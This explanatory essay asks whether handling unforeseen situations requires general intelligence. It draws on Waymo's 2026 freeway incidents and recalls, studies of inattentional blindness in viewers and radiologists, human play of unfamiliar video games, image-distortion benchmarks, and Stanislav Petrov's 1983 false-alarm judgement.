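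*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes two incidents that led the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The department issued the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

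Eight days later, Waymo filed the two November recalls. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, which it said had caused no collisions or injuries. California's ban remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and providing more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

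### What the record says about understanding

The low crash rates are good evidence that much of safe driving doesn't require human-level general intelligence. A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much fast reactions can achieve. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before hitting the child. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so the braking removed at least seven-eighths of it. The car only had to detect someone in its path and brake quickly. But a driver who expected children to run out near a school might have approached more slowly, and federal investigators opened inquiries into the crash.

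This evidence doesn't exclude a need for broad knowledge, because Waymo's system includes a VLM and people who give remote advice.

The failures with police are the best evidence that some understanding is missing. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by the motoring journalist Mack Hogan, describes the first time he met a "traffic break", in which a patrol car zigzags across all the lanes with its lights on to slow everyone down. He was confused, but he guessed that the officer didn't want to be overtaken, so he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo in San Francisco tried to drive past. Hogan used general knowledge about police to cope with something he had never seen, which Marcus and others think machines can't do well enough.

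A rule never to overtake a police vehicle with flashing lights that is blocking the road would have worked here, without any theory of what the officer wanted. But police also wave drivers past a crash, sometimes through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, and then the car has to move. Each exception makes the rule longer. Hogan thinks developers will have to solve such cases one by one, and is optimistic that they can. Marcus's 2023 prediction that there would always be something new has held up so far.

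Morrison's point about edge cases supports a different explanation. Every driver and every driverless-car company knows about roadworks, police officers and school buses. If a car mishandles them, its developers may have collected too few examples, tested too little or set the wrong priorities. On this view, most of Waymo's failures are poor handling of foreseen events and have little to do with unforeseen inputs. The school bus fault fits this explanation well because a software release introduced it, and the flood does too because the car had detected it.

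The closed lanes are harder to classify. Construction zones are common, but workers can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in endlessly many ways, so this common kind of scene includes many rare layouts. Someone who knows what cones are for can cope with most of them. Waymo's June update was meant to fix this problem, but cars entered closed lanes again within months, which suggests the update didn't generalise well enough. However, Waymo had also extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so we can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether the rate had fallen.

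If the trouble is mainly poor coverage, more examples and better testing should make failures rarer, including in layouts the developers did not use for training. If the cars lack a more general grasp of what people on the road are trying to do, repairs should keep working in the layouts that prompted them but failing in others. Regulators could distinguish these explanations by testing each repair on new layouts before the cars return to the freeway, and publishing the failure rate per encounter.

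Even that would not settle whether broad knowledge helps, because the public record doesn't show what the VLM contributed in any of these incidents. Waymo's own example of a scene that calls for a VLM is a police officer using hand signals at a collision. In the traffic break, the VLM may have misread the scene. It may also have understood the scene but produced its output too late, or the world decoder may have given that output too little weight. Only the first would be a failure of the VLM's understanding. Waymo could investigate this by replaying each incident in its simulator with the VLM's signal removed, delayed or corrected, and comparing what the car does.

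## Are people good at handling the unforeseen?

Hogan had never seen a traffic break, but he guessed what the zigzagging patrol car meant. Most drivers could tell a similar story. If general intelligence were enough for robustness, people would handle outliers reliably. Psychologists have tested whether they do, often by showing people something absurd while they are busy with something else.

### A gorilla among basketball players

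For *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) made 75-second videos of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted the passes of one team. After about 45 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla costume walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

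Of the 192 viewers in the final analysis, 46% missed the event. Some had watched a version with partly transparent figures, which made the task harder, but a third of those who watched ordinary footage also missed it. When viewers had to keep separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, the share who missed it rose from 36% to 55%. Noticing the event had little to do with how accurately viewers counted, so those who noticed it weren't simply neglecting their task.

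Psychologists call this failure inattentional blindness. The gorilla was black, and 58% of viewers who followed the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. Viewers were thus more likely to notice the gorilla when it resembled the players they were watching. An OOD detector should do the opposite and flag an input more readily the less it resembles the usual ones.

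Some viewers who deny noticing anything may have seen more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, a red line flashed while people judged the shape of a cross. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% then chose the correct side for the line, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if 27% of them had registered where the line was and the rest had guessed.

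In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for several seconds. About 71% of the people shown the shape said they had noticed something, and so did 7% of those shown nothing extra. These people were using a strict threshold, like a detector set to avoid false alarms. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, a threshold that made both kinds of error equally likely would lead 84% of people shown the shape, and 16% of those shown nothing extra, to say they had noticed something.

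This result matters more to theories of consciousness than to robustness. The people who denied seeing the shape did only slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and form, and someone with so faint an impression of a hazard is unlikely to act on it.

### Experts miss things too

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on inattentional blindness in surgery, radiology and other medical work. In the best known, from 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. The 25 people without medical training who were also tested all missed it.

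De Cassai and colleagues later hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees. Only 34, or 4.9%, reported it. More people probably noticed it, because the researchers relied on them to mention it when invited to comment on the case.

Radiologists can also miss unexpected things that, unlike the gorilla, matter to the patient. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with real medical problems. Of 50 radiologists who were looking for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the same scan and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues question whether all such errors are inattentional blindness in the strict sense, since radiologists know that a scan may contain other problems, but they add that the cause makes no difference to the patient.

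The radiologists could certainly recognise these things. Hults and colleagues also mention a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60. Both groups had much the same knowledge, but the second had a reason to apply it.

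Evidence from other professions is mixed. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla inside a print. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) think this is because experts learn to filter out whatever doesn't help them compare prints.

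Differences in mental ability don't seem to matter much either. In *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015) found that working memory weakly predicted who would notice an object in one of their tasks, and that no cognitive measure did in the others. Hults and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 74 groups of people that also found little connection. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noticing improves steadily with general ability. They don't prove that intelligence is useless for noticing, though, because everyone in these studies had a human level of it.

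Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023) found in *The visible gorilla* that people readily notice unexpected objects that move fast, even while concentrating on something else. They tested 4,493 people in three experiments, according to Neuroscience News. People apparently have a built-in response to fast movement, which helps them even when they don't understand what the object is. This response doesn't help radiologists, because their scans don't move.

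### Working with a machine's help

Technical aids can make people worse at noticing unexpected things. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Some saw an ordinary camera picture, and others saw one on which a computer had drawn the outlines of arteries and nerves. Those who saw the outlines steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed the screw or the optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who saw the ordinary picture.

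The outlines may not be the cause. In another experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation without handling any equipment, and added graphics made no clear difference to whether they noticed a swab left at the edge of the picture. How busy they were did matter. Of those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who were also counting the movements of instruments.

Someone who supervises an automated car has a different problem, since there may be almost nothing to do until the car makes a mistake. Hults and colleagues note that people tend to miss rare objects even when they know that one may appear. Supervisors might therefore get worse at catching failures as the machine improves. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, so that one failure in every 1,000 hours goes uncaught. If engineers make failures ten times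 rarer, but the supervisor now misses half of them, there will be one uncaught failure in every 2,000 hours. The machine is ten times better, but the combination is only twice as good. (These numbers are invented.)

### Games in which nothing looks familiar

People do much better when the task itself is new. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave people a small game without explaining its goal or rules. Players had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They finished in 1.8 minutes on average.

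To find out how they did it so quickly, the researchers changed the game's appearance or controls while leaving its basic structure alone. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
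| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the real objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did, so wrong expectations were worse than none. Two very general expectations mattered most: that things which stand out are worth investigating, and that things which look alike behave alike. In the version with no visual clues, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up even though the payment rose from $1 to $2.25, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard this version was.

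The changes might also have made the screen harder to read for any player. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a program that started with no knowledge of the world on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its neural network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things. The program was far slower than people, needing about 4 million actions in an early version of the experiment where people needed 3,000.

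This is good evidence that people learn new games quickly because the games are only partly new to them. People solved all of the ARC-AGI-3 games in testing, and those games also let players use their basic ideas about objects.

Prior knowledge can be a handicap too. In another small game, a robot and a princess were visible and rewards were hidden in the empty space around them. All the clues suggested that the princess was the goal, so people went straight to her, which ended the game. Like the radiologists, they had no reason to look for anything else, and they missed the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

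### Distorted pictures

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were far better than machines at recognising objects in distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) repeated the comparison with distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. People still did better than most models when the picture was broken into a mosaic or scrambled by glitches, but the best models matched or slightly outperformed people. When part of the picture was covered or its brightness was altered, the models were usually more accurate than people. No vision model of 2025 had anything like human general intelligence, so recognising familiar objects under strange conditions doesn't seem to require it.

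People and models both still have difficulty naming the distortion. In *DistortBench* (2026), the best of 18 models was right 61.9% of the time. Individual people averaged 60.2%, and a majority vote among them reached 65.7%, but the human sample was too small to establish that the vote was better than the model.

Different pictures can be hard for people and for machines, even when their overall scores are similar. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models with 49 kinds of alteration and found that how bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. A mild blur, like a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, while enlarging or warping the picture lowered it by up to 34. So a tester who judges by eye which pictures are too strange for a model will often be wrong.

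### The officer who doubted the alarm

The most famous human success with an unforeseen input occurred on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Tension was high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the US National Park Service. Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports, but he judged it to be false. The warning was the result of a satellite error.

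Physics Today gives his reasons. He thought a real American attack would involve many missiles, because five could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Bayes' rule shows how much the first reason could contribute. Suppose that, given the tension, an alarm was ten times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack. Suppose also that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, whereas half of all faults would look like this. The odds of an attack are then

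(1/10) × (0.01/0.5) = 1/500

The numbers are invented, but the calculation uses a description of what the alternative would look like, which an OOD detector usually lacks. Petrov had one because he knew something about how countries fight wars. That knowledge could have misled him, for example if the Americans had planned to destroy a few command posts first.

His success is poor evidence of how often people get such decisions right. With a single trial, the formula behind the rule of three gives 1 − p = 0.05, so one success can't rule out a failure rate of 95%. Adding the people who doubted the moonrise alarm at Thule makes two successes, which still can't rule out a failure rate of 78%. Even that overstates the evidence for human judgement, because these cases weren't picked at random but are retold because they ended well. If an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear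 war, there might be no one left to record it.

Petrov also had an advantage over the radiologists, because the alarm had already drawn his attention to the problem and he only had to work out what it meant. The radiologists would have recognized the gorilla at once if they had noticed it, but nothing drew their attention to it. General knowledge greatly helps people interpret something new once they have noticed it, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice it.
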